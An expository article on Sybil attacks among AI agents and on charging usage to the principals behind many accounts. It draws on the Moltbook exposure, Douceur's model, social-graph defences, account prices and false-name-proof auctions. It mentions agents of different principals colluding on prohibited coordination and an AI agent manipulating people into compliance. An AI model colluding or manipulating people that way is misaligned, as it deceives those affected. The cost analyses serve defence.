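# Sybil attacks and principal accounting in systems of AI agents

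## Agents, accounts and the people behind them

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many identities so that a system counts them as separate participants. The tactic is older than AI. For example, one person with a dozen email addresses can write a dozen reviews of the same product. AI agents are programs built on an AI model that take actions on someone's behalf, such as queries, purchases or posts. They make Sybil attacks much easier because a program can open the accounts and keep them all busy. A per-account limit or score is then a poor guide to what any one person or organisation is doing.

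Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became the best-known example in early 2026. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January as a forum modeled on Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Within days the site reported about 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or roughly 88 agents per owner.

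### What Wiz found in Moltbook's database

The researchers took the number from the site's own records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* recounts that they were browsing like ordinary visitors when they found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about which rows a visitor may read. Moltbook had none, so anyone with the key could read and change the whole database. One table listed the agents, each with the secret token that served as its login. Another, named "owners", held email addresses and X handles for a little over 17,000 users. Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and the last fix was in place about three hours later.

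Mass registration was easy. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 days of activity on the site, reports that one call to the site's programming interface, with no login, creates an agent, which a human then verifies by email and a post on X. Wiz found no limit on how fast anyone could repeat the call. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site, said he could register a million agents in minutes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites a post in which Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. A few days later, Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, gave the figure as 1 million.

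The ratio of 88 is the total number of agents divided by the total number of owners, so it doesn't show how many agents a typical owner had. If Nagli's million accounts were among the 1.5 million, one researcher held two thirds of them, and the other owners had an average of about 29 each. Many agents may also have had no owner on record, since *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. An average of 88 is therefore compatible with a few very large fleets, many unclaimed agents, and thousands of owners with a single agent each.

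Each entry in the owners table is an account, and one person can open several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site had no mechanism to detect even a single human account that controlled hundreds of agents, so it was poorly equipped to notice one person using several accounts. The true number of people could be below 17,000 if some held several accounts, or above it if unclaimed agents belonged to people who never signed in. Wiz's finding is solid evidence that the number of agents on the site was almost useless for estimating the number of people, but weak evidence of how many agents any one person controlled.

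Most of the registered agents were also inactive. Over fourteen days, Li found posts or comments from 55,932 of the 1.5 million, under 4%. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second, until the platform intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched 27,270 agents for signs of a common operator, such as identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, or names that differ only in a number at the end. It found at least one sign in 3,734 agents (13.7%), but three or more in only twenty. The measure is loose because the signs include an agent's replies to its own posts, which don't link it to any other agent, and because unrelated agents can produce identical text by copying the same viral template.

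### Identities, principals and accounting

An identity is anything a system treats as one participant, such as an account, a key, a wallet or a registered agent. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who should answer for its actions and costs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government's industry department, defines the term similarly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) uses it more broadly and allows for artificial principals, so one agent can be the principal of another. The narrower sense is more useful for accounting because a bill must ultimately go to someone who can pay it.

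Attribution means establishing which principal is behind an action or an identity. Reid and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include working out which agent in a chain caused a failure. They treat identifying the accountable principal behind a known agent as a separate step that can fail on its own. Linking, which requires less than attribution, means concluding from evidence that two identities share a principal, whether or not anyone knows the principal's name. Moltbook's owners table provided a form of attribution, though an unreliable one, and *Agents in the Wild* attempted linking by searching for matching posts and names.

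A cap is an upper limit on what one identity or one principal may use or do. Principal accounting means adding up the queries, costs and actions of all the identities that share a principal and charging the total to that principal. No research field goes by that name. Computer scientists have worked on parts of the problem as resource accounting, which measures who uses how much of a shared machine or service. Economists study false-name-proofness, which a rule has if no participant gains by taking part under more than one identity. Newer work on agent identity deals with credentials that tie an agent to whoever runs it. Schroeder de Witt describes the wider study of security among interacting agents as similarly scattered across game theory, cybersecurity, complex systems and several other disciplines, with limited exchange between them.

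### A cap of 100 queries a day

Suppose an AI provider allows each account 100 queries a day, and one principal holds 50 accounts. The principal can make 50 × 100 = 5,000 queries a day without any account exceeding its limit. In general, a cap of *c* per account lets a principal with *k* accounts use up to *k* × *c*.

If the provider instead applies the same cap per principal, it adds up the queries from all 50 accounts and stops answering when the total reaches 100. The principal can divide those queries among its accounts in any way, but 50 accounts get it no more queries than one would.

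Lowering the cap per account is a poor substitute for counting by principal. To hold this principal to 100 queries a day, the provider would have to allow each account only two. Every honest customer with a single account would then get only two queries a day, and the principal could restore its old allowance of 5,000 by opening another 2,450 accounts.

The better rule works only as well as the provider's knowledge of which principal holds which accounts. If the provider links 40 of the 50 accounts, it treats those 40 as one customer with 100 queries, while the remaining ten still get 100 each, for a total of 1,100. With *m* of the *k* accounts linked in one group, the allowance is (*k* − *m* + 1) × *c*. Even a provider that links 49 of the 50 leaves the principal with 200 queries, twice the intended limit. A provider can also make the opposite error by mistaking 50 strangers on one office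 network for a single principal, which leaves them 100 queries to share, or two each.

### Four relations between identities and principals

Most caps rely on identities and principals matching one to one. When they do, counting accounts gives the same result as counting principals, so there is no need to find out who is behind each account.

In the example above, one principal holds many identities, so counting accounts overstates the number of participants and understates what each of them uses. A Sybil attack depends on this many-to-one relation between accounts and principal, and the accounts used in the attack are called Sybil identities.

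Sometimes many principals stand behind one account. Reid and colleagues describe two ordinary ways this happens inside a company. Several people's agents may act through a shared service account, or a single agent may serve several people without the logs recording whom it did each task for. Counting accounts then undercounts principals. Fifty colleagues who share an account get one person's allowance, and if one of them misuses the service, a ban affects them all. Proxy services, resellers that pass many customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts they control, combine this case with the previous one because they connect many people to many accounts.

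An identity can also be stolen. On Moltbook the exposed tokens made this easy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes a token as in effect an agent's proof of identity, and anyone who held one could act as that agent. Wiz found that a single call could take over any account on the site, including those with the highest reputation scores. Theft is a problem for principal accounting because properly kept records may still attribute the thief's actions to the victim. It also weakens a rule of one identity per person, because a thief with 50 stolen accounts appears in the records as 50 distinct and genuine principals, each of whom would pass an identity check.

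### Collusion and ordinary fleets of agents

A Sybil attack has one principal behind it, whereas collusion involves several distinct principals who coordinate, or whose agents do so without instructions. Reid and colleagues call it algorithmic collusion whenever agents of different principals converge on coordinated behaviour that the rules prohibit. The agents may discuss their plans openly, signal covertly, or simply observe one another's prices and stop undercutting.

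When fifty sellers raise their prices on the same morning, they may belong to one firm or to fifty. The two cases can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies. If one firm owns all fifty sellers, a marketplace that counts by principal will count one seller instead of fifty. If fifty separate firms own them, it will correctly count fifty, and the prices will stay high. The query cap has the same gap when applied per principal, because fifty separate customers who agree to pool their results can still collect 5,000 answers a day, even if each customer's total is correct.

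Reid and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which a single party poses as many independent traders to evade competition enforcement. They classify it as collusion, although strictly speaking collusion requires more than one party.

A Sybil attack occurs when a count or limit depends on participants being separate and the system wrongly treats them as separate. Running many agents is not in itself an attack. Commercial coding tools routinely start several worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel, and a company may run hundreds of agents under one billing account. A firm that runs 50 agents on one shared budget deceives no one, but it would commit a Sybil attack if it signed up those agents as 50 new customers to collect 50 free trials. By this test, a Moltbook owner with 88 agents, all openly linked to one handle, did nothing wrong by registering them. It would become a Sybil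 attack if the agents voted for one another's posts and the site counted the votes as if they came from 88 independent voters.

### The Australian framework

Reid and colleagues published their framework in August 2026. It makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not commit the government to any course of action, but it covers Sybil attacks among AI agents in unusual detail for a document prepared for a government. It sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. These range from systems where a single organisation runs every agent, through systems where several organisations share an agreement and some infrastructure, to the open internet, where agents meet strangers. Sybil attacks are mainly a problem on the open internet, because no party there has the standing to issue identities to everyone, while an organisation that issues all the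 identities in its own system can see who holds them.

The framework illustrates the attack with a reputation system. One malicious agent registers identities A, B, C and D, and uses the first three to report good dealings with D. Another agent considering business with D looks up its history, finds what appear to be three satisfied partners, and goes ahead. This is the classic attack that the computer scientist John Douceur described in 2002, in which one party invents several pseudonyms. Reid and colleagues extend it to an attacker who compromises other people's agents and speaks through them.

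The main text defines a Sybil attack as a single *agent* presenting itself as many counterparties, while the glossary refers to a single *party*. The difference matters for any system that tries to enforce a limit, because a principal who runs 50 agents with one account each does not break a rule against agents with several accounts. Only the glossary's wording covers this case, which cheap agents make likely.

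The framework cites Moltbook's 17,000 owners as some evidence that identity fabrication is already happening. Nagli's million test accounts show how easy fabrication was, but the ratio of accounts to owners alone cannot show how many people fabricated identities or whether they meant to deceive anyone.

Reid and colleagues suggest three controls against Sybil attacks. Proof of personhood would give each human at most one root credential, from which all of that person's agents would derive theirs. A visible binding between agent and principal would let an agent checking D see that A, B and C have the same owner and discount their praise. Statistical detection looks for clusters of accounts with similar metadata or behaviour, as online shops do to find fake reviews. It needs no cooperation from the accounts, but it acts after the fact and yields probabilities instead of proof. Reid and colleagues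 acknowledge that current personhood checks, which rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, are hard to scale. They also report that, as of August 2026, no reputation system in use had the identity infrastructure needed to resist Sybil attacks.

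## Why identities cannot simply be counted, and what each one costs

Reputation systems remain open to Sybil attacks partly because the members of an open network cannot determine, on their own, how many separate parties it contains. John Douceur made this argument in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the Microsoft Research paper that introduced the term. The paper concerns peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or run tasks for one another without going through a company. Such a system protects a file by keeping copies on several computers. If three of those computers are one machine under three names, a single failure destroys all three copies. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always present several identities, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

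### Douceur's model

The model's assumptions favor the defenders. Principals, which Douceur calls entities, broadcast messages through a network, and every message reaches everyone within a bounded time. No attacker can block other principals' messages or break standard cryptography. Honest principals follow the rules and present one identity each, while dishonest ones may do anything their resources allow. An attack that works under these conditions should also work on a real network, where messages get lost and attackers can interfere.

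An identity can be as simple as a cryptographic key. The key lets others recognise the identity later and prevents impostors from using it. But a key cannot show that two identities have different owners, because anyone can generate a second key.

A computer in this network receives only messages and must decide which identities to accept. It can rely on a trusted agency, on its own tests, or on other participants vouching for an identity. Douceur examines how well the last two methods work without a trusted agency.

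### Testing identities directly

Two identities can show that they are distinct only by performing a task that one principal could not perform alone. Douceur describes tests of bandwidth, storage and computing power. A computer can test bandwidth by requiring replies within a short interval. It can test storage by sending each identity a large block of random data to keep, then asking for small excerpts. To test computing power, it can give each identity a different random number *y* and ask for *x* and *z* such that a hash of all three ends in *n* zero bits. Because nobody can predict a hash without computing it, the only way to find an answer is trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, while checking an answer takes a single computation.

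The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. Under Lemma 1, an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can present ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down). If the slowest honest laptop solves one puzzle a minute and the attacker's machine solves 8.5, the attacker can pass as eight participants.

Even this bound holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Lemma 2 covers the case where a computer tests newcomers one after another. The attacker can then solve a puzzle under one name and use the same machine to solve the next under another. With one-minute puzzles, an attacker using the slowest laptop in the network can acquire 60 identities in an hour and 1,440 in a day, with no upper limit. Storage is a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts, so the attacker must keep all the data for as long as the identities exist.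 But the test works only if the data fills most of each participant's disk, which leaves honest participants little room for anything else.

AI agents make the assumption of similar resources less realistic when a test measures human effort. Douceur's paper opens by quoting Judith Donath, a researcher of online communities, who notes that some people claim one can have as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create. Agents supply that time and energy. A principal whose software can pass 1,000 tests in parallel, each meant for one person, has a ρ of 1,000.

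### Vouching by accepted identities

Testing every newcomer is slow, so a computer might also accept any identity that *q* already accepted identities vouch for. Lemma 3 shows that dishonest principals can then add as many identities as they like if there are at least *q* of them, or if their combined resources match those of *q* of the weakest honest participants plus one more for each member of the group. For *q* = 3, three colluding principals are enough, as are two whose combined resources match those of five such participants. The group first gets three identities accepted through the ordinary tests, and these vouch for all the rest. The attacker has reached this point in the Australian framework's example, where A, B and C praise D.

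Vouching also fails if honest computers test newcomers at different times. Suppose that 100 honest computers each accept any newcomer with five vouchers. Even with the weakest machine, an attacker can divide the 100 into 20 groups of five and take each group's tests at a different hour, under a different name. Each group then vouches for the name it tested, so all 100 computers accept all 20 names. With 20 identities per attacker, a system that can survive if up to a third of its identities are dishonest can survive only if at most a sixtieth of its principals are dishonest. In general, by Lemma 4, an attacker can obtain ⌊*C*/*q*⌋ identities, where *C* is the number of honest computers and *q* is the number of vouchers required.

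A system avoids all four results only if its participants have nearly identical resources, everyone conducts the tests at the same moment, and each new identity needs more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at scale. The proofs are short and hard to fault, so a critic has to show that some real system meets the conditions or use information the model leaves out, such as an account's behaviour over months.

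### What a central authority changes

An authority can ask for something that messages on the network cannot provide, such as a passport or a signed contract, and issue one identity to each person who has it. Other participants then only need to check that the authority issued the identity. Credentials for AI agents work this way.

Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is CFS, a shared file store that names each computer partly by its internet address. It therefore relies on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the allocation of addresses. Douceur warned that a privacy feature proposed for the newer IPv6 addresses would inadvertently undo much of the protection this gives against Sybil attacks.

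*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) lists three drawbacks of a central authority. People worldwide may not agree on one they trust, an attack on it can disable the whole system, and requiring payment or sensitive documents drives users away. The first problem is smaller for a company that sells access to an AI model, because it already issues every account on its own service. But a company can control every account without knowing who holds it, as Moltbook showed.

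### Weighing work or stake instead of counting

Blockchains allocate influence by resources instead of counting participants. In proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, participants compete to solve hash puzzles, and each one's chance of adding the next block of transactions is proportional to its computing power. In proof of stake, the chance is proportional to the coins a participant has locked up. A miner with 10% of the computing power has 10% of the influence whether it uses one identity or a thousand.

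Tying influence to work or stake is suitable if influence may properly follow wealth. Cheap AI agents do little to weaken this method, since an extra agent brings no extra coins or mining hardware. An AI provider can do the equivalent by charging for every query, so that 50 accounts pay as much in total as one account would for the same use. But to give each person a free allowance or one vote, the provider must still count people. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network of AI models that rank one another's answers. It objects that work and stake favour participants with more capital, and proposes a test of ability instead. However, one principal can run a capable model under many names, so Lemma 1 applies to a test of ability as it does to any other test of resources.

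Proof of work is a poor way to limit identities in a system that counts them. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026), a proposal for tasks that AI cannot easily solve, argues that keeping any number of identities takes roughly the same computing power, because the owner of the hardware can spread its power over all of them. That is too pessimistic for a system that gives each identity its own puzzle, since the total work then grows with the number of identities. Such puzzles fail because some machines are much faster than others. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a high-end graphics card computes the hashes about 3,500 times as fast as an ordinary processor core, and a mining chip about 65 million times as fast. If 10,000 honest participants each solve one puzzle per period on one core, an attacker with a single graphics card can hold 26% of the active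 identities, and one with ten cards can hold 78%.

### Social ties as a limit

SybilGuard relies on the fact that a program can create a million accounts in a day but an attacker can't get people to trust them that quickly. It represents the network as a graph, with a node for each identity and a link between each pair of people who know and trust each other, such as colleagues or relatives. Sybil identities can have any number of links among themselves, but they link to honest users only where the attacker has persuaded a real person to trust one of them. Yu and colleagues call these links attack edges.

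Each participant sends a route of fixed length through the map, and one participant accepts another only if their routes cross. The routes look random, but each node fixes in advance which outgoing link follows each incoming link, so two routes that arrive by the same link continue together. Routes from the Sybil side can reach honest nodes only through the few attack edges, and routes that share an edge merge after it. An honest node then accepts at most one identity for each position along the merged route. In a network of a million honest users, with routes of about 2,000 steps, each attack edge admits at most about 2,000 Sybil identities, however many the attacker creates.

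In a network of a million honest users, SybilGuard can accept about 2,000 fake identities for each trust relationship an attacker forms with an honest user. Its successor, *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008), uses many short routes through the network and reduces that figure to about ten. To outnumber the honest users, an attacker needs nearly 100,000 trust relationships under SybilLimit, compared with about 500 under SybilGuard.

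Both designs require the honest part of the network to be "fast mixing", meaning that a short random walk through it can end almost anywhere, regardless of where it starts. The SybilLimit paper reports that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim checked the property more widely in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, and *Keep your friends close* reports that measured mixing times exceed the values such designs had used. Networks with demanding ties, such as co-authorship, also mixed more slowly than those with casual ties, so the assumption behind these defences holds least well in the networks whose ties are hardest to forge.

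Another assumption is that Sybil identities link mainly to each other and have few links to honest users, known as attack edges. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had no links to other fakes. The minority that did formed 7,094 groups, 98% of them with fewer than ten members. Most of these linked accounts belonged to one very large group, but it was too loosely connected for the usual algorithms to detect as a community. The fakes had befriended ordinary users instead, so there were many attack edges. However, SybilGuard requires stronger ties than online friendships, so the finding is mainly evidence against applying the method to ordinary social networks.

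AI agents may make stronger ties easy to forge as well. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners presented as human, one of whom was an AI agent. Participants reported more trust in the agent and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The sample is small, and a week of texting builds a weaker tie than a friendship between colleagues. Forging 100,000 relationships once required a large staff to keep up the conversations. In one scam operation that the researchers mapped, 87% of the roughly 300 workers found targets and built trust by text. If agents can do that work, SybilLimit still caps the identities per forged relationship, but the cap no longer makes a large attack expensive. Flow-based reputation, which limits how much trust can pass through any one link,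 also depends on ties being scarce.

### When one resource serves many identities

Most services instead try to make each identity cost money by asking for a phone number, a payment card or an internet address. They assume that someone who wants 100 accounts must pay for 100 of these. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) examines what happens when one of these can be used for several accounts.

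Let the resource cost *K* and serve up to *m* identities, and let each identity cost a further *c* that nobody can share, such as the price of solving a CAPTCHA. A service that assumes separate payment expects *g* identities to cost *g*(*K* + *c*). An attacker who fills each resource before buying another pays

*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*,

where the brackets round up, because nobody can buy part of a phone number. With *K* = $1, *m* = 5, *c* = $0.10 and *g* = 100, the service expects the attack to cost 100 × $1.10 = $110. The attacker buys 20 numbers for $20 and spends $10 on the rest, for a total of $30. The service has overestimated the cost by a factor of 3.7.

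In this model the factor never exceeds (*K* + *c*)/(*K*/*m* + *c*), which is at most *m*. The error on a single extra identity can be larger. For example, an attacker with 101 accounts has 21 numbers, and the last number has room for four more accounts. The next account costs 10 cents, an eleventh of the $1.10 that the service expects.

AI agents can lower *c* by making accounts cheaper to open and run. If *c* falls from 10 cents to one, the 100 accounts cost $21, while the service's formula gives $101. The formula then overstates the cost by a factor of 4.8, close to the maximum of five. As labour gets cheaper, the defence depends more on the one resource that the attacker can share.

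Sharing a resource among several identities does not always save an attacker money. If a cheaper resource serves only one identity, an attacker with few accounts will buy that instead. Maleki and colleagues prove that sharing starts to save money at an exact number of identities, which a service can calculate from prices and capacities alone. They propose a sharing cap, which limits the identities per resource to just below that number. Sharing then never saves the attacker money, and a user with one account pays the same as before.

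### Phone numbers

The main example uses prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts. A one-time verification code cost 14 cents and served one account. A SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. In the model, each card serves five accounts, because 58% of the abusive accounts in the study were on phone numbers shared by five or more accounts. CAPTCHAs and email addresses added about half a cent per account. An estimate that counts a separate verification for each account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 if SIM cards cost 42 cents and 4.3 if they cost 14 cents.

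Market prices at the time were consistent with this. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, less than the 14.6-cent minimum price of verifying a single account. Sellers must have used the same phone numbers for multiple accounts or found a cheaper source of numbers, but the data don't show which.

A SIM card costs 42 cents, as much as three codes, so it saves money only if it serves at least four accounts. A cap of three accounts per number therefore removes the saving. The table compares this cap with other measures for an attacker who wants 60 accounts and switches to the cheapest method after each change. The last column gives the largest factor by which a per-account estimate overstates the attacker's cost.

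| Measure | Attacker pays for 60 accounts | Honest user pays for one | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.38 | 14.6 cents | 1.62 |
| Codes cost 1 cent more | $5.38 | 15.6 cents | 1.74 |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | $5.50 | 14.6 cents | 1.59 |
| Each account costs 1 cent more | $5.98 | 15.6 cents | 1.56 |
| At most four accounts per number | $6.64 | 14.6 cents | 1.32 |
| At most three accounts per number | $8.74 | 14.6 cents | 1.00 |

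Raising the price of a code hurts only honest users, because the attacker doesn't buy codes. Maleki and colleagues call such an increase regressive. This happens when the cheapest option for a single account is not the cheapest in bulk.

When everyone buys the same resource, a higher price can also raise an honest user's cost more than an attacker's cost per account. In the earlier example, doubling *K* to $2 raises an honest user's cost by a dollar, to $2.10, but raises the attacker's cost per account by only 20 cents, to 50 cents. Adding the dollar to *c* instead also brings the honest user's cost to $2.10, but it raises the attacker's cost per account to $1.30. If a service must raise a price, it should choose one that every account must pay separately. Even then, honest users may pay a lot for a modest improvement. On the phone data, cutting the overestimate from 1.62 to 1.2 this way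 would make an honest account 2.3 times as expensive.

A sharing cap has drawbacks that the model leaves out. The service must link each account to its phone number, and a family that shares one number may reach the limit. Google says it limits accounts per number but doesn't publish the limit. Attackers can also reuse a number on other services. If a $1 number opens one account on each of 100 services, each account costs one cent, even though every service enforces a cap of one account per number. The model covers only one service at a time, and Maleki and colleagues leave sharing across services to future work.

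### Tor's limit on relays

The Tor network hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays, which are computers run mostly by volunteers. To make it expensive for one party to run many relays, Tor limits how many may share an internet address. It raised the limit from two to four in February 2023 and to eight at the end of June.

Maleki and colleagues calculate how this changed the cost of controlling a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden websites. With 2,814 honest relays, an attacker needs 938. These require 469 addresses under a limit of two relays per address, but only 118 under a limit of eight. The attack becomes 25% cheaper if an address costs as much as running a relay, and 68% cheaper if it costs 20 times as much. Over all the price ratios they considered, the reduction ranges from 8% to 72%.

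Nobody has documented the true ratio, and the calculation doesn't show that anyone exploited the change. The network also grew to about 4,340 such relays by late August, so an attacker needed more of them to reach a quarter. If an address costs the same as running a relay, that growth more than cancels the saving, but if an address costs five times as much, the attack is still 28% cheaper than in February. Tor relaxed its limit because addresses were scarce, but relaxing it helps an attacker most when they are scarce.

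### What fake accounts cost

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced a daily index of phone verification prices that covers 197 countries and more than 500 online platforms. In the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A platform that asks for a Japanese number therefore relies on a central authority, much as CFS relied on ICANN.

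Phone verification offers weak protection if the platform accepts numbers from any country. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and few readers will notice where it was registered. Worldwide, a verification cost an average of 8 cents for one of Meta's platforms and 10 cents for X. WhatsApp and Telegram, where the phone number reveals its country, averaged $1.02 and 89 cents. Their prices rose by 15% and 12% in the month before national elections, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

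List prices understate the cost of a working account. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. At 26 cents an attempt, with no refunds, a working account cost $1.24 with the first vendor and less than 29 cents with the second. Much of the difference depends on whether the vendor uses physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. When Maleki and colleagues put the American and British prices into their phone model and kept the older figures for everything else, the overestimate ranged from 1.18 to 4.32.

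Accounts with more behind them cost more:

- **Accounts made by hired people.** *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for people. Eight offers involved credential or account fraud, with a median price of $13 per worker. One person's account thus costs about 50 times as much as an American phone verification, but the worker may bring a real identity with it.
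- **Profiles with identity documents.** Gressel and colleagues learned from insiders that scam operations often paid $70 to $100 for IDs with which to set up social media profiles.
- **Accounts with an audience.** *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one site, at a combined asking price of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. Asking prices are a poor guide, however. The 1,590 transactions with a disclosed amount totalled $1.16 million, an average of about $730.

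Whether these prices deter an attacker depends on what an extra account earns. Under a false-name-proof rule it earns nothing, so even a free account isn't worth opening. Under other rules, accounts can be very cheap relative to their effect. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) models an attack on Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate corrections to one another's posts. It estimates that an eligible account costs about $3 a month and a rating about 5 cents. If swinging one note took 20 ratings, the attack would cost $60 for 20 accounts and $1 for the ratings. The same accounts could then swing 29 more notes that month for another $29, so the attacker would amortize the cost over time instead of over identities, at an average of $3 a note.

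### The cost of keeping an identity

A one-time charge deters attackers less the longer an account lasts. An account that costs *K* and survives *T* periods costs *K*/*T* per period, so a $1 account that collects a free monthly allowance for a year costs about 8 cents a month. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues therefore look for a charge that every identity must pay each period.

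Requiring each identity to check in regularly doesn't stop one machine from maintaining many identities. A single laptop core signed check-in messages for almost 80,000 identities within two seconds. One alternative is a verifiable delay function, a computation whose steps must run in sequence, so that extra processors cannot speed it up, and whose result others can check in milliseconds. At the start of each period, the system publishes a fresh random value. Every identity must combine this value with its own key, run the computation and submit the result before a common deadline. An attacker cannot start early without the random value, or use one result for two identities, because each result depends on a key. The deadline must be common because, by Douceur's Lemma 2, an attacker who could run the computations one after another would need only one machine.

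In the experiments, each core kept one identity active per period. The scheme also narrows the speed gap that makes hash puzzles ineffective. The fastest known processor is two to eight times as fast as an ordinary or slow one, and the researchers assume a factor of about 28 for an attacker with specialised chips. An attacker with 100 cores and a sevenfold speed advantage would hold 6.5% of the active identities in a system with 10,000 honest participants.

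AI agents don't weaken this test, because a more capable agent cannot finish the computation any sooner. But with a ten-second computation every hour, the guaranteed minimum cost of processor time is below one cent per identity per month. The stronger barrier is the number of cores that must run at once, about 143,000 for a million identities. A company that already owns that many cores could keep all million identities active. But an honest user whose phone is three times slower than the reference machine would need 30 seconds of computation every hour to keep one identity.

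## When acting under many names pays

Whether an extra account is worth creating depends on the rule that allocates the queries, money or votes. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) defines a false-name-proof auction rule as one under which each bidder does best by bidding honestly under a single name, whatever the other bidders do.

### A test for splitting

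Suppose a rule gives a benefit *b*(*x*) to an identity that holds *x*, which may be money, data or voting credits, and each identity costs *c*. A principal with a total of *X* can keep it all under one name or divide it equally among *k* names. Splitting pays when

*k*·*b*(*X*/*k*) − *kc* > *b*(*X*) − *c*.

Using *k* identities is worthwhile only if the extra benefit exceeds the cost of the *k* − 1 additional ones. The table applies this test to five common rules, leaving out that cost.

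| Rule | Benefit under one name | Benefit under four names |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cap of 100 free queries per account | 100 queries | 400 queries |
| One vote per agent | 1 vote | 4 votes |
| Equal shares of $100, with nine other participants | $10.00 | $30.77 |
| Quadratic voting with 100 credits in total | 10 votes | 20 votes |
| Shares of $100 in proportion to coins, with 10% of all coins | $10.00 | $10.00 |

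Under a flat cap, every account brings the same benefit, so an attacker has no natural point at which to stop adding them. If each account allows 100 queries worth $1 in total and costs 10 cents, the thousandth account earns a net 90 cents, just as the second did. Extra votes are valuable only if they change the result. If a proposal leads by 520 votes to 480, an opponent needs 41 extra votes to defeat it and gains nothing from fewer. At 10 cents an account, the attack pays if defeating the proposal is worth more than $4.10.

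With equal shares, each new name also shrinks the share that every name receives. A principal with *k* names among nine other participants collects *k*/(*k* + 9) of the pot. If the pot is $100 and each name costs $1, the principal profits most with 21 names. It then collects $70 and spends $21 on names, while the nine others get $3.33 each instead of $10.

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel about a question by buying votes, with *v* votes costing *v*² credits. One account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, while four accounts with 25 credits each can buy 20 in total. In general, splitting the same credits evenly among *k* accounts multiplies the votes by √*k*. If a vote is worth $1 to the principal and an account costs $1, the best plan is 25 accounts with four credits each, which buy 50 votes. The attack is stronger if the system gives every new account 100 free credits,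 because four accounts can then buy 40 votes.

### Why only proportional rules are neutral

Some rules have the opposite fault and make merging profitable. If a provider gives large discounts to its biggest customers, small customers save money by pooling their orders under one account, and the provider can no longer tell who they are.

A rule that makes splitting unprofitable must give a combined holding at least as much as its parts, so *b*(*x* + *y*) ≥ *b*(*x*) + *b*(*y*). A rule that makes merging unprofitable must give the combined holding at most that much. A rule that does both must therefore satisfy *b*(*x* + *y*) = *b*(*x*) + *b*(*y*). A holding of *x* cents then receives as much as *x* separate holdings of one cent, so the benefit is proportional to the holding, with *b*(*x*) = *x*·*b*(1).

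When influence or benefits are proportional to the resources a person holds, splitting those resources among many names gains nothing, but people are treated unequally. In proof of stake, for example, influence follows wealth. Free trials, basic allowances and one vote per person deliberately break this proportionality, so a person can gain by using several names.

A proportional rule also requires a resource that the attacker can't copy, such as coins rather than files. If a service pays for each item of data, a supplier gains nothing by splitting its items among several accounts, but may gain by submitting the same items twice.

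### False names in auctions

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can bid on bundles of goods, for example because two goods are worth more together than apart. The standard design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, allocates the goods to maximize their total value to the bidders. Each winner pays for the loss it causes the others, which is the value they would have received if that winner had not bid, minus the value they actually receive. When every bidder has one name, honest bidding is the best strategy.

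Suppose one bidder values two goods at 6 each, or 12 for both. A rival offers 8 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. If the bidder uses one name, it wins both goods and pays 8, because the rival would otherwise have won the pair, which it values at 8.

Now the bidder enters under two names, each of which bids 6 for one good. If the first name were absent, the rival would win the pair, which is worth 8 to it. When the first name takes part, the second name receives a good worth 6, so the first name pays 8 − 6 = 2. The second name also pays 2, so the bidder gets both goods for 4 instead of 8. The bidder saves 4 because VCG treats the two names as different bidders and subtracts the value of each name's good from the other name's payment.

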